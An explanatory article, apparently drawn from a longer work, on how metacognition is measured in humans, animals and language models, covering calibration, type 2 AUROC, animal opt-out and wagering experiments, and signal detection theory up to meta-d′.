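# Testing whether AI systems know what they know with methods from human and animal metacognition research

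## What does it mean to know what you know?

Metacognition is the capacity to monitor and regulate one's own thinking. A student uses it when she notices that she hasn't understood a chapter and rereads it. The psychologist John Flavell introduced the term in the 1970s, but experimenters have asked people to rate their confidence in their answers since the 1880s. In 1911 the psychologist V. A. C. Henmon concluded that confidence and accuracy generally go together, but not closely enough to make confidence a reliable index of accuracy. Later research on memory, perception and decision-making largely agrees, as Fleming and Lau (2014) recount in *How to measure metacognition*.

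Since about 2023 researchers have applied these methods to machines, chiefly image classifiers and language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude). Servajean and Servajean (2026) give a practical reason in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*. A system that errs one time in ten is much more useful if it can mark the answers most likely to be wrong, because its users can then concentrate their checking on those. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) reviewed the work on large language models (LLMs) in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found no agreed definition of metacognition. Some researchers use the word for a model reflecting on its output and revising it, others for a model's internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true.

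### The answer and the judgment about the answer

Each test involves two tasks. The type 1 task is to make a primary judgment, such as which way a cloud of dots is drifting, what animal is in a photograph, or what the answer to a trivia question is. The type 2 task is to judge that answer, mainly whether it is correct. Facts about the world determine the right type 1 response, but the right type 2 response depends on how the subject did on the type 1 task, so it can differ between subjects who are asked the same question. For example, if two people are asked for the capital of Australia, the one who answers Canberra should be confident and the one who answers Sydney should not.

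Fleming and Lau start from a table that crosses accuracy with confidence. High confidence in a correct answer counts as a type 2 hit, and high confidence in a wrong answer as a type 2 false alarm. Suppose a subject answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and expresses high confidence in 63 of the right answers and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. The type 2 hit rate is 90% and the false alarm rate is 20%, and the gap between them indicates that the subject can tell right answers from wrong ones. A subject with high confidence in 90% of both right and wrong answers is more confident overall, but that confidence does not distinguish between the two.

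Researchers need to compare confidence with accuracy answer by answer. Some studies instead ask people to rate their memory from one to ten and compare the rating with a test score. Fleming and Lau object that a single rating cannot show whether a mismatch comes from reluctance to admit a poor memory or from being unaware of it. The objection also applies to asking a chatbot whether it is good at chemistry.

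### Calibration and metacognitive sensitivity

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. A forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain on many days is well calibrated if it rains on 60% of them. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a system's confidence separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones. A system can be well calibrated and still have poor metacognitive sensitivity.

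*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) compares two imaginary systems that each answer 100 questions. System A gives every answer a confidence of 90% and gets 90 right. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence is useless for finding the ten mistakes because every answer has the same number. System B gets only 80 right, but its mistakes are easy to find because it gives 95% to each correct answer and 60% to each wrong one. Its average confidence is 88%, eight points too high, and this average understates the miscalibration because the answers given 60% are never right. Expected calibration error, a standard summary in computer science, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. It is zero for System A and 16 points for System B, which has a gap of 5 points on eighty answers and 60 points on the other twenty.

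B is still more useful, because its user can accept every answer given at 95% confidence, look up the other twenty, and end with no errors. A's user must look up all hundred or accept ten mistakes. The type 2 AUROC measures this difference. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. B scores 1 and A scores 0.5, which is chance level. B's miscalibration is also easy to correct, since anyone who has watched it for a while can learn to treat 95% as right and 60% as wrong. This doesn't work for A, because it gives every answer the same confidence.

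Calibration still matters to a user who takes the confidence rating literally. Servajean and Servajean imagine a subject who gives 100% to every correct answer and 99% to every wrong one. The subject's sensitivity is perfect, but anyone who acts on an answer rated 99% is acting on a wrong answer. Real systems tend to be imperfect in both sensitivity and calibration. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, had a type 2 AUROC of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions and was more confident than it was accurate.

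Sensitivity scores are hard to compare because they depend partly on how well a subject does the task. A subject who performs a two-choice task at chance gets half the answers right by luck, and nothing in the subject's evidence could distinguish those answers from the wrong ones, so sensitivity has to be zero. As the subject gets better at the task, more information also becomes available for judging the answers. If one system is better at the task than another, it may therefore show higher sensitivity without being any better at self-assessment. Psychologists devised the measure meta-d′ to take this into account.

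### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around it picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how often the random draw picks less probable tokens.

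The probabilities can be used directly as a confidence signal. If a model is asked for Argentina's capital and gives "Buenos" a probability of 0.6 and then "Aires" 0.99, the probability of the whole answer is the product, about 0.59. Its logarithm, the answer log-probability, is about −0.52. Researchers prefer logarithms because the product of many probabilities becomes extremely small, whereas logarithms can be added. Cacioli divides the sum by the number of tokens, which gives −0.26 here, so that long answers do not score badly just for being long.

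This signal, however, applies to a particular wording, while we want to know the model's confidence in the claim. A model that divides its probability between "Buenos Aires" and "The capital is Buenos Aires" gives each a modest score, although both are the same answer. Cacioli therefore describes the log-probability as a measure of fluency that happens to rise with accuracy. Multiple-choice questions mostly avoid this problem because one can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D. For open questions, Steyvers and Peters describe another method, which is to let the model answer, ask it in a separate query whether the answer is true, and compare the probabilities it assigns to "true" and "false".

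Researchers can estimate a model's confidence without access to its probabilities by asking it the same question repeatedly, with random sampling. If the model answers Buenos Aires in eighteen of twenty runs and Montevideo in two, its confidence in Buenos Aires is 90%. Grouping answers by meaning keeps differences in wording from affecting the count. Steyvers and Peters note that this resembles a theory of human confidence in which people feel certain when the candidate answers that come to mind agree.

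Verbal confidence is what the model writes when a user asks how sure it is, such as "I'm 70% sure" or "probably". The model generates this rating token by token, like any other text, so the rating need not agree with the probabilities behind the answer. A model may therefore show good sensitivity in its log-probabilities and poor sensitivity in its ratings, so anyone who claims that it "knows what it knows" has to specify which signal they mean.

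The signals also differ in whether the subject or the researcher judges confidence. Steyvers and Peters compare token probabilities to the behaviour of rats, which wait longer for a food reward when they have better grounds for their choice. This somewhat overstates the similarity, because waiting is the rat's own behaviour. A researcher can compute a log-probability that plays no part in what the model does next, so it is closer to an electrode reading.

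Post-training complicates this. Pre-training produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers train the model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, often by having people compare responses and rewarding the kind they prefer. People tend to prefer responses that do not hedge, and Steyvers and Peters suggest this as one possible reason models seem reluctant to express uncertainty. Liu and colleagues add that the same training can alter the underlying probabilities, so it would be a mistake to assume that the log-probability shows the model's real confidence and that training has distorted only the verbal rating.

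### Weak and strong definitions

Most of this research defines a system as having metacognition on a given task to the extent that its confidence distinguishes its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Cacioli adopts a version of this definition that explicitly requires no second system monitoring the first, and cites research on animals as precedent. Anyone can measure metacognition defined this way, but a simple mechanism can satisfy the definition. A model that is good at geography and bad at chemistry would score fairly well by expressing more confidence whenever a question mentions a river. Topic is a surface cue, a feature of the question that predicts correctness without any access to the system's own state.

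A stronger definition requires that monitoring also control behaviour. It goes back to Nelson and Narens (1990), who in *Metamemory* divided thinking into an object level, which does the remembering or reasoning, and a meta-level, which holds a model of the object level. In monitoring, the meta-level receives information from the object level; in control, it starts, continues or stops what the object level does. Each can occur without the other. For example, a language model would monitor without controlling if its log-probabilities closely tracked its errors but it kept answering regardless. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this standard to AI agents, examining for each finding what the model monitors and whether the result affects its later steps. Google DeepMind's framework for tracking progress towards general intelligence, set out by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues in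 *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), also includes control in its definition, but it judges a system by what it can accomplish and leaves open how it does so.

The most demanding definition of metacognition requires a second process that evaluates the first. In *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, Fleming and Daw (2017) worked out what this would involve. Suppose a person is judging whether dots drift left or right, and treat the noisy visual evidence as a number, positive for right and negative for left. In a first-order model, the number's sign gives the choice and its distance from zero gives the confidence. This observer can be unsure but can never believe that it has just made a mistake, because if the number had favoured left, it would have answered left. Its confidence therefore never falls below 50%. In a post-decisional model, further evidence arrives after the choice and can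 push the number across zero, so confidence in the choice can fall below 50%.

In the second-order model, confidence is based on a separate number that is correlated with the one behind the choice. The observer has to infer the evidence the decision was probably based on, much as one would when judging somebody else's decision, and can use its own response as a clue. If I learn nothing from a second look at the dots, but I have just pressed "right" and am usually reliable, then "right" is probably correct. In one simulation, confidence in that situation was about 70%. The model predicts that people's confidence should distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones better when they rate it after responding than before. Fleming and Daw found this pattern in an existing experiment, in which people judged whether a word solved an anagram. The result is suggestive, but people who rate later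 have also had longer to think, which would help under the post-decisional account too.

The philosopher Joëlle Proust (2019) objects that including a second-order process in the definition settles in advance what research ought to find out. Her objection seems methodologically right. Discrimination is a minimum that researchers can measure in any system, and it is better to treat control and second-order evaluation as hypotheses about the systems that reach that minimum.

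### What each kind of test can support

Psychologists use four main kinds of test. In confidence ratings, the subject answers and then says how sure it is. In an opt-out test, the subject may decline a trial and take a safe outcome instead of risking a penalty. In post-decision wagering, the subject bets on an answer it has already given. In tests of error monitoring, the subject detects its own mistake after responding, without outside feedback.

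Confidence ratings can show that a subject meets the working definition, but on their own they show little more. In a well-known pattern, confidence rises with the strength of the evidence when people are right and falls with it when they are wrong. Researchers once hoped this pattern would reveal the underlying mechanism, but Fleming and Daw showed by simulation that all three of their models produce it, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

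Opting out and wagering involve control, because the subject's choice now depends on the signal. An opt-out replaces an answer, so a subject could in principle decide by assessing the question alone, whereas a wager concerns an answer that already exists. Neither design demonstrates a separate evaluator. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) discusses an experiment in which monkeys judged the direction of moving dots and on some trials could choose a sure but smaller reward. They took the sure reward when the motion was weak, and on those trials neurons that accumulate evidence for the choice itself showed intermediate activity. The experimenters concluded that the decision evidence was enough to explain the behaviour, with no distinct monitoring process. Langland-Hassan's *Unwitting Self-Awareness?* also takes up the philosophical worry that an animal that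 opts out may only be judging the trial difficult, which need not be a thought about its own mind any more than "this room is hot" is.

Error detection goes furthest beyond what the pure first-order model can explain, because that model does not allow a subject in a two-choice task to report that its last response was probably wrong. But such a report does not show that a second process detected the error, since the first may have kept working after the response. Experiments since the 1960s have found that people readily correct their own slips without feedback, and do it less well when the stimulus was very brief. Yeung and Summerfield take this to suggest that the original evidence is still coming in after the response. Evidence for a second-order process would have to include signs that the subject's own response entered into the judgment, as in the anagram experiment.

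A language model's low confidence rating can express doubt without showing that the model has detected a mistake. On an open-ended question with dozens of possible answers, its best guess may have a 30% chance of being right. To detect a mistake, the model would have to judge another answer better than the one it gave. Processing after the response happens automatically, because the answer becomes part of the input for every later token, but it is unclear whether this further computation adds any information about correctness. Steyvers and Peters suspect that language models may form no second-order evaluation of their answers unless somebody prompts them for one.

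## How do you test an animal that cannot say how sure it is?

A confidence rating works only if the subject understands the question "how sure are you?". Animals cannot answer it, so since the 1990s psychologists have designed tests in which an animal shows how confident it is through its behavior, such as skipping a trial, waiting longer for a reward, or staking more on its answer. The same designs are attractive for testing language models, which can write "I'm 70% sure" simply because people often write such things.

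Robert Hampton, a psychologist at Emory University, set out the requirements for such a test in a 2009 review, *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*. The test needs a type 1 task on which the animal's accuracy varies, and a second behaviour, such as skipping, that might reflect monitoring. Experimenters then check whether the two are related, for example whether the animal skips the trials it would have got wrong. If an animal passes, Hampton calls it metacognitive in a broad sense, but most of the dispute is about how animals pass.

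### The uncertain response

J. David Smith and colleagues published the first of these experiments, on a bottlenose dolphin, in 1995. The dolphin heard a tone between 1200 and 2100 Hz and pressed a left paddle if it was exactly 2100 Hz, or a right paddle if it was lower. It made more mistakes as the tones approached 2100 Hz, where it tended to press left. The experimenters then added a third paddle, which let the dolphin swap the trial for an easy one with a 1200 Hz tone. It rarely pressed this paddle after low tones but pressed it more often as the tones neared 2100 Hz. Rhesus monkeys later behaved in much the same way when they judged the density of pixels on a screen.

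In 1998 Smith's group moved from perception to memory. Monkeys saw four random polygons one after another, then a single polygon, and had to indicate whether it had been in the list. Like people, they remembered the first and last items best. When they could decline to answer, the listed polygons they declined most often were those from the middle. They could not have done this by learning which polygons were hard, because the experimenters assigned 101 polygons to the four positions at random, and nothing on the screen at test showed where in the list a polygon had been.

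One result from that experiment fits less well. Both monkeys declined most often when the polygon had not been in the list. This made sense for one monkey, Abel, who did badly on those trials, but the other, Baker, got most of them right. Hampton suggests checking how long each monkey took to answer. If Baker was slow to reject unlisted polygons, and slow answers had earned fewer rewards in the past, he may have been reacting to his own slowness.

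### Choosing before the test appears

In both of these experiments the animal saw the problem and the option to avoid it at the same time. Hampton separated the two in an experiment published in 2001. A monkey saw an image, waited through a delay, and then had to pick out the image it had seen. Hampton lengthened the delay until the monkeys made many mistakes but still did better than chance. At the end of the delay, before the test images appeared, the monkey could accept the test and get a favourite food for a correct answer, or decline it and get a less desirable food for certain. On other trials it had to take the test.

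The monkeys were more accurate on the tests they accepted than on the tests Hampton made them take. If they had declined at random, they would have been equally accurate on both, so the difference shows that they tended to decline when their memory was poor. Hampton also varied how much they could remember. When he showed no image at the start, the monkeys overwhelmingly declined, and they declined more often after long delays than after short ones.

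Higher accuracy on trials an animal chooses to take than on trials it is forced to take, which Crystal (2019) calls accuracy divergence, has become a standard sign of metacognition, but it is easy to misread when trials differ in difficulty. Suppose an animal gets 95% of easy trials and 55% of hard ones right, and half the trials are of each kind. Its accuracy is 75% when it has to take every trial. If it can decline trials and skips four in five of the hard ones because they look hard, it takes 50 easy trials and 10 hard ones out of every 100, and gets about 88% of them right. It appears to know which answers it would get wrong, but it has only sorted the stimuli by how hard they look. Researchers therefore have to compare chosen and forced trials of equal difficulty.

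*Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons* (Kiani and Shadlen, 2009) reports the moving-dots experiment that Yeung and Summerfield discuss, which tested monkeys' confidence by offering them a smaller but certain reward. Two monkeys watched the dots for 100 to 900 milliseconds and, after a delay, looked towards one of two targets to report the direction. A correct report earned a drink, and a wrong one earned nothing and led to a short time-out. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared at least half a second after the dots had gone, and looking at it always earned about 80% of the full reward. Ignoring the time-out, a monkey would get the most to drink by choosing this sure target whenever its chance of being right was below about 80%.

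The monkeys chose the sure target more often when the motion was weak or brief. When they turned it down, they were more accurate than on trials where it never appeared. This held at almost every combination of motion strength and duration, and also when Kiani and Shadlen replayed the same dots. Because the replayed stimulus was identical, something that varied inside the monkey must have guided the choice. Neural recordings also support this. The intermediate activity that Yeung and Summerfield describe was already present before the sure target appeared, when the monkey could not know whether it would be offered, and random fluctuations in the neurons' firing helped predict whether the monkey would choose it.

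### Waiting and betting

When an animal opts out of a trial, nobody finds out whether its answer would have been wrong. In 2008, Adam Kepecs, Zachary Mainen and colleagues avoided this problem with a task in which rats smelled a mixture of two odours and went left or right depending on which was stronger. Mixtures close to half and half were the hardest. In one version, the reward came late, and the rat could keep waiting or give up and start a new trial. According to *Decision making, errors, and confidence in the brain* (Rolls, Grabenhorst and Deco, 2010), rats were more likely to give up after a wrong choice than after a right one. In a Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory press release reprinted by Medical Xpress (2008), Kepecs called confidence estimation a core part of decision-making that probably exists throughout the animal kingdom.

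A follow-up by Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, used waiting time as a graded measure of confidence. Ten rats had to keep their snouts in the port they chose, where water arrived after 0.5 to 8 seconds if the choice was correct. The rats got no signal after an error. On 10–15% of correct trials, the experimenters withheld the water to measure how long a rat would wait after a right answer as well as after a wrong one.

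Lak and colleagues worked out how long a rat ought to wait. As time passes without water, an error becomes more likely, and at some point the rat would do better to start again. If C is its confidence that it chose correctly, τ the time constant of the reward delays (1.5 seconds) and κ the average rate of reward it could earn elsewhere, the best waiting time is

τ × ln[ (C / (1 − C)) × ((1 − κτ) / κτ) ].

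Suppose a rat can expect one reward every 7.5 seconds by moving on, so κτ = 0.2. It should wait about 5.4 seconds if it is 90% confident and about 2.7 seconds if 60% confident, and leave at once if its confidence is 20% or less. Since κ stays roughly the same throughout a session, differences in waiting time between trials should come from confidence.

The rats' behaviour matched the model closely. For the same odour mixture, they had chosen more accurately on trials where they waited longer. As the mixtures got easier, they waited longer after correct choices and for less time after errors, the pattern that Fleming and Daw found in all three of their models. When the experimenters inactivated the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, waiting times tracked confidence less well, but the rats judged the odours as accurately as before. Reporting confidence thus depends on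 tissue that the choice does not need. That is consistent with a second-order process, although the area could also carry a first-order signal to the behaviour that uses it.

In experiments that Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace published in 2007, monkeys answered a question and then, before learning whether they were right, bet a large or small number of video tokens that they could later exchange for food. The monkeys bet more on easy trials, and they continued to bet sensibly when the experimenters switched them from a perceptual task to a memory task.

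### The sceptical case

In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed what became known as Morgan's canon, the rule that researchers should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. The rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that an animal monitors its own mind. The lower faculty that sceptics usually have in mind is associative learning, in which an animal learns to repeat actions that have been rewarded in similar circumstances.

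The dolphin could have learned when to use the third paddle from rewards alone. Over thousands of trials, it could have learned that pressing the right-hand paddle after a 1300 Hz tone nearly always earns a reward, while after a 2080 Hz tone either paddle earns one only some of the time. The third paddle always leads to an easy trial and so to a slightly delayed reward. If the dolphin simply does whatever has earned the best rewards after similar tones, it will use the third paddle only near 2100 Hz, without needing to know anything about itself.

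The philosopher Peter Carruthers makes a related argument that doesn't rely on associative learning. He accepts that animals have beliefs and desires of varying strength. A monkey that weakly believes the dots are moving right will prefer a sure reward to the gamble, but its belief is about the dots, not about its own certainty.

In his 2009 review, Hampton sorted the possible explanations for why animals decline tests they would probably fail into four groups. Environmental cues are features of the stimulus or the test that predict failure, such as a tone's frequency or the length of a delay. Behavioural cues are things the animal itself does. Monkeys often look back and forth between options when they don't know the answer, for example, and an animal can learn to decline whenever it does this. Response competition can occur when the answer keys and the decline key are available together.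 An animal that knows the answer responds quickly, while one that doesn't is more likely to end up pressing the decline key. The last group is introspection, in which the animal responds to a private state such as the strength of a memory.

The table gives Hampton's verdict on whether each simpler explanation could account for the results.

| Experiment | Environmental cues | Behavioural cues | Response competition |
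|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin and tones | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys and lists of polygons | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys choosing before a memory test | Ruled out | Unlikely | Ruled out |
| Monkeys betting tokens after answering | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |

Introspection remains possible in every row, but so it would in any experiment, because researchers can reach it only by eliminating the alternatives.

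### How the defenders reply

The defenders' strongest evidence is in the third row. Hampton's monkeys chose before the test images appeared, so they could not have been reacting to their own hesitation over the images or to an answer key competing for their attention. They saw new images every day, and their habit of declining carried over to trials with no image to remember. Hampton notes that a monkey might still have learned to recognise when it was inattentive, perhaps from its posture, and to decline then. But this explanation fits the trials without an image only if seeing an image is what makes the monkey attentive. Hampton tentatively concluded that introspection was the most likely explanation.

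Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018) later extended the method to a more complex kind of memory in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*. Their monkeys had to remember the order of events. The difficulty depends partly on how many other events came between the ones being ordered, and the monkeys avoided the harder tests.

To control for reward history, Couchman, Coutinho, Beran and Smith had humans and monkeys complete a whole block of trials before receiving any feedback (*Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, 2010). The feedback then came out of order, so subjects could not tell which trial had earned which reward. Both species still declined the hardest trials. The researchers interpret this as a sign of a higher-level decision process, though one that need not involve self-awareness.

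Le Pelley's *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals* (2012) argues that simple reinforcement learning explains these results too. Deferring feedback weakens the link between action and reward but doesn't remove it. A monkey still tends to earn fewer rewards in a block where it guessed on several hard trials than in one where it declined them, and over many blocks a learner that only strengthens whatever preceded reward can learn this difference. Crystal likewise discusses models that produce accuracy divergence without any metacognition. Such a model can even explain the result with identical dots. The dots are the same on each replay, but the brain's response to them is noisy, so an animal that has learned to avoid the gamble when its impression is near the boundary will decline when it is likely to be wrong.

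Under this last explanation, the animal declines because of the state of its own evidence on that occasion. Its behaviour therefore distinguishes its likely errors from its likely successes, which meets the working definition of metacognition. Proponents of these models dispute only the further claim that something monitors that evidence. The associative account works best when an animal has had long training with a fixed set of stimuli. It less easily explains why monkeys decline appropriately the first time Hampton shows them no image.

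Smith and Michael Beran similarly conclude, in their own assessment of the field, that associative mechanisms explain some of its important results poorly. Smith, Jackson and Church (2019), in *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty*, add that always defaulting to associative explanations looks cautious but has its own risks. I think this is right about Morgan's canon, which guards against crediting animals with too much but not against crediting them with too little. The rule also becomes hard to apply when the "lower" explanation has to draw on a different cue in every experiment. Heyes (2012) finds overstatement on both sides, with some researchers treating associative learning as the only way animals can think and others writing as if animals did not use it at all.

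Hampton (2019) is less guarded than he was ten years earlier. He states that monkeys are sometimes metacognitive and that some of this metacognition appears to rest on introspection of private states. He also reports that monkeys benefit more from the chance to decline a test when they can see it, so they probably use several signals, including some that only the test itself provides. Pigeons have not reliably passed these tests, and capuchin monkeys have done much worse than rhesus monkeys. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a 2024 review, judges the evidence for rhesus monkeys to be strong and finds no significant differences among the great apes.

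### Why a bet is not a pure measure of confidence

People can report their confidence in words, but researchers have also asked them to bet on their decisions. In *Post-decision wagering objectively measures awareness* (2007), Persaud, McLeod and Cowey argued that bets reveal whether people know a decision was right, without the uncertainties of verbal reports. They used three tasks in which people do better than they seem to realise. The first tests blindsight, in which a patient with damage to the visual cortex reports seeing nothing in part of the visual field but can still guess correctly about what is there. In an artificial grammar task, participants study strings of letters and then judge whether new strings follow the same hidden rules. In the Iowa gambling task, they draw cards from decks with different payoffs and gradually come to prefer the better ones.

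Participants in all three did well but failed to bet high on their correct decisions, and Persaud and colleagues concluded that they were unaware of being right. The neuroscientist Christof Koch welcomed the method in *Betting on Consciousness* because it avoids making people examine their own awareness, which can disturb it. According to *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* (2024), its proponents also expect money to bring out knowledge that people are too unsure of to mention. The neuroscientist Anil Seth disputed the claim about awareness in a 2008 reply, *Post-decision wagering measures metacognitive content, not sensory consciousness*. His objection doesn't count against using wagers to study metacognition, because researchers in that field want to measure people's judgments about their own decisions.

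Aaron Schurger and Shlomo Sher raised a more damaging objection in 2008, about people's attitude to losing. In the grammar task, participants staked 1 or 2 units on each decision and won the stake if they were right or lost it if they were wrong. If the chance of being right is p, a stake of s gains s(2p − 1) on average. At p = 0.7, the small stake gains 0.4 and the large one 0.8. Anyone doing better than chance should therefore always bet 2, and someone purely guessing has no reason to prefer 1.

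People may bet 1 because they don't know that they are doing better than chance, as Persaud and colleagues assumed, or because they know it but dislike losing. Many people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, which economists call loss aversion. If a loss feels λ times as strong as an equal gain, the large stake is attractive only when the probability p of being right is greater than λ / (1 + λ), which is two thirds when λ = 2. At that level of loss aversion, someone who is correctly 60% sure will bet low every time and look unaware.

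Changing the payoffs does not solve the problem. Suppose that a high bet wins 2 or loses 4, while a low bet wins or loses 1. A person who cares only about average winnings should bet high above 75% confidence, so each bet is now the better choice at some confidence levels. But if losses weigh twice as much as gains (λ = 2), the switch happens at about 86%. An observer who sees a low bet cannot tell whether it reflects lower confidence or stronger loss aversion.

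Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, tested how loss aversion affects bets by varying wager size and stimulus visibility separately. Their signal detection model predicted that loss aversion would change how people bet even when they saw the stimuli equally well, and it did. Most of the change was in the criterion, the level of evidence at which people switched to a high bet. Researchers can allow for that by measuring how well bets separate right from wrong answers, regardless of how many bets are high. But when people could barely see the stimuli, their bets also separated right from wrong answers less efficiently, so a change in the stakes could be mistaken for a loss of awareness.

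To make participants less cautious about betting, *Paradoxical Interaction between Ocular Activity, Perception, and Decision Confidence* told them that they could bet high all the time but not low all the time. However, a person who always bets high gives no information about which answers were right. A cleaner solution is to remove losses. Participants choose between a prize for a correct answer and the same prize from a lottery with stated odds, so the worst outcome is to win nothing. Someone who prefers the prize for a correct answer to a 70% lottery must think their answer is more than 70% likely to be right.

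Opt-out tests have the same problem, because animals have their own attitudes to risk. In *Dolphins on the witness stand*, Goldsmith and Koriat (2003) criticized animal research for not doing enough to separate monitoring from control. An animal that rarely opts out may be bad at sensing when it is wrong, or it may be good at this but willing to take risks.

### What a convincing study has to control

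No single design rules out every other explanation, because some of the controls conflict. An animal that chooses before the test cannot react to its own hesitation, but it can only predict whether it will remember, because it has no answer to judge yet. If the animal bets after answering, it can judge an actual answer, but it has also experienced how long that answer took. Kornell's monkeys placed smaller bets after slower responses. Experimenters can control for this by comparing bets on right and wrong answers that took equally long. If the bets still differ, the animal is using more than its response time.

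The experimenter should change the payoffs and the stimuli separately. If a larger penalty makes the subject decline more often, but its choices still separate its right answers from its wrong ones equally well, the penalty has changed its willingness to gamble but not its monitoring. Forced trials should appear at random among the free ones, and the experimenter should compare the two at the same difficulty, preferably with repeats of the same stimulus. With new stimuli, the first few trials provide most of the evidence, because after that the subject may have learned which ones have poor payoffs.

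Even then, a subject may be relying on information that anyone could use. Hampton gives the example of a psychologist who is asked two questions. If a colleague asks whether she remembers the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, she has to search her memory, which nobody else can do for her. If a friend asks whether she could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, she will probably say yes, but the friend could have predicted that just as well from her profession. Hampton calls the mechanism behind the first answer private and the one behind the second public. To control for public mechanisms, experimenters can give an outside observer the stimuli and the subject's past results, then test whether the subject predicts its own errors better than the observer does, as it should if it has privileged access. Experimenters who can alter what the subject knows, as Hampton did by leaving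 out the image, can also check the subject's confidence against what it ought to be.

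## How does meta-d′ separate knowing from knowing that you know?

A raw score for metacognitive sensitivity mixes skill at the task with skill at self-assessment. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how an observer chooses based on noisy evidence. They fit the theory to the subject's choices, calculate how informative confidence could have been, and compare that with how informative the subject's confidence ratings were.

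### Sensitivity and criterion

An observer again judges whether dots drift left or right. The noisy evidence is a number that tends to be positive for rightward motion and negative for leftward motion. In the standard model, the numbers for each direction form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve, and both curves have the same standard deviation, which is the unit of measurement. The distance between their centres is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). With zero midway between the centres, the rightward curve is centred on d′/2 and the leftward curve on −d′/2. The observer answers "right" whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off, the criterion c.

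Nobody can see the evidence, but d′ and c follow from the answers. A hit is the answer "right" when the dots drift right, and a false alarm is the same answer when they drift left. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)].

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. 80% of the curve lies below 0.84, so z(0.8) = 0.84, and by symmetry z(0.2) = −0.84. If an observer has 80% hits and 20% false alarms, the criterion lies 0.84 below the centre of the right-hand curve and 0.84 above the centre of the left-hand one. The centres are therefore 1.68 apart, which is d′, and the criterion is midway between them, so c is 0.

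Another observer, with 90% hits and 34% false alarms, gets only 78% of answers correct, but d′ is still about 1.7. The difference is in c, which is about −0.43 and reflects a preference for answering "right".

### Confidence as a pair of extra cut-offs

The simplest way to add confidence to this model is to add a cut-off on each side of the criterion. Suppose the first observer, with d′ = 1.68, reports high confidence when the evidence is above 1 or below −1, and low confidence otherwise. When the dots drift right, the evidence exceeds 0 on 80% of trials and exceeds 1 on 44%, so 0.44/0.80, or about 55%, of the correct "right" answers get high confidence. When the dots drift left, the evidence exceeds 0 on 20% of trials and 1 on 3.3%, so about 16% of the wrong "right" answers get high confidence. These are the type 2 hit rate and the type 2 false alarm rate. For any upper cut-off k,

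type 2 hit rate = [1 − Φ(k − d′/2)] / [1 − Φ(c − d′/2)]

type 2 false alarm rate = [1 − Φ(k + d′/2)] / [1 − Φ(c + d′/2)],

where Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve below x. The formulas for "left" answers are mirror images.

If the cut-offs move outwards, the observer becomes more cautious and both rates fall. Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every position of the cut-offs gives the type 2 ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve. Experimenters get points on the curve from confidence ratings. With a four-level scale, they can count ratings of 2 or more as "high", then 3 or more, then only 4, which gives three points. The area under the curve is the type 2 AUROC.

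Some researchers took the simpler approach of putting the two type 2 rates into the formula for d′, which gives a "type 2 d′". But the formula requires bell-shaped curves, and the evidence behind correct answers is a bell curve with one end cut off at the criterion. In *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*, Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013) calculated that an ideal observer whose d′ is 1 could have a type 2 d′ of 0.40 or 0.95, depending only on where they placed the criterion and the confidence cut-offs.

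### Why the type 2 AUROC rises with d′

The type 2 AUROC does not need bell-shaped curves, but it does depend on performance. For an unbiased ideal observer who grades confidence finely and gets a proportion p of answers right, the area is

[Φ(d′/√2) − p²] / [2p(1 − p)].

| d′ | Correct answers | Type 2 AUROC of the ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 1.68 | 80% | 0.76 |
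| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

In every row the observer uses all the evidence to set its confidence, so its self-monitoring is equally good throughout. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, attributes the rise to guessing, because fewer answers are guesses when the task is easier. The same problem affects scores for machines. Steyvers and Peters report a type 2 AUROC of 0.778 for GPT-3.5, but we cannot tell from that score whether the model monitored itself well or found the questions easy.

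### Working backwards to meta-d′

Since d′ and the criterion determine the ideal observer's type 2 ROC curve, we can also work backward from an observed curve to the d′ that would have produced it. Maniscalco and Lau (2012) named this value meta-d′ in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*.

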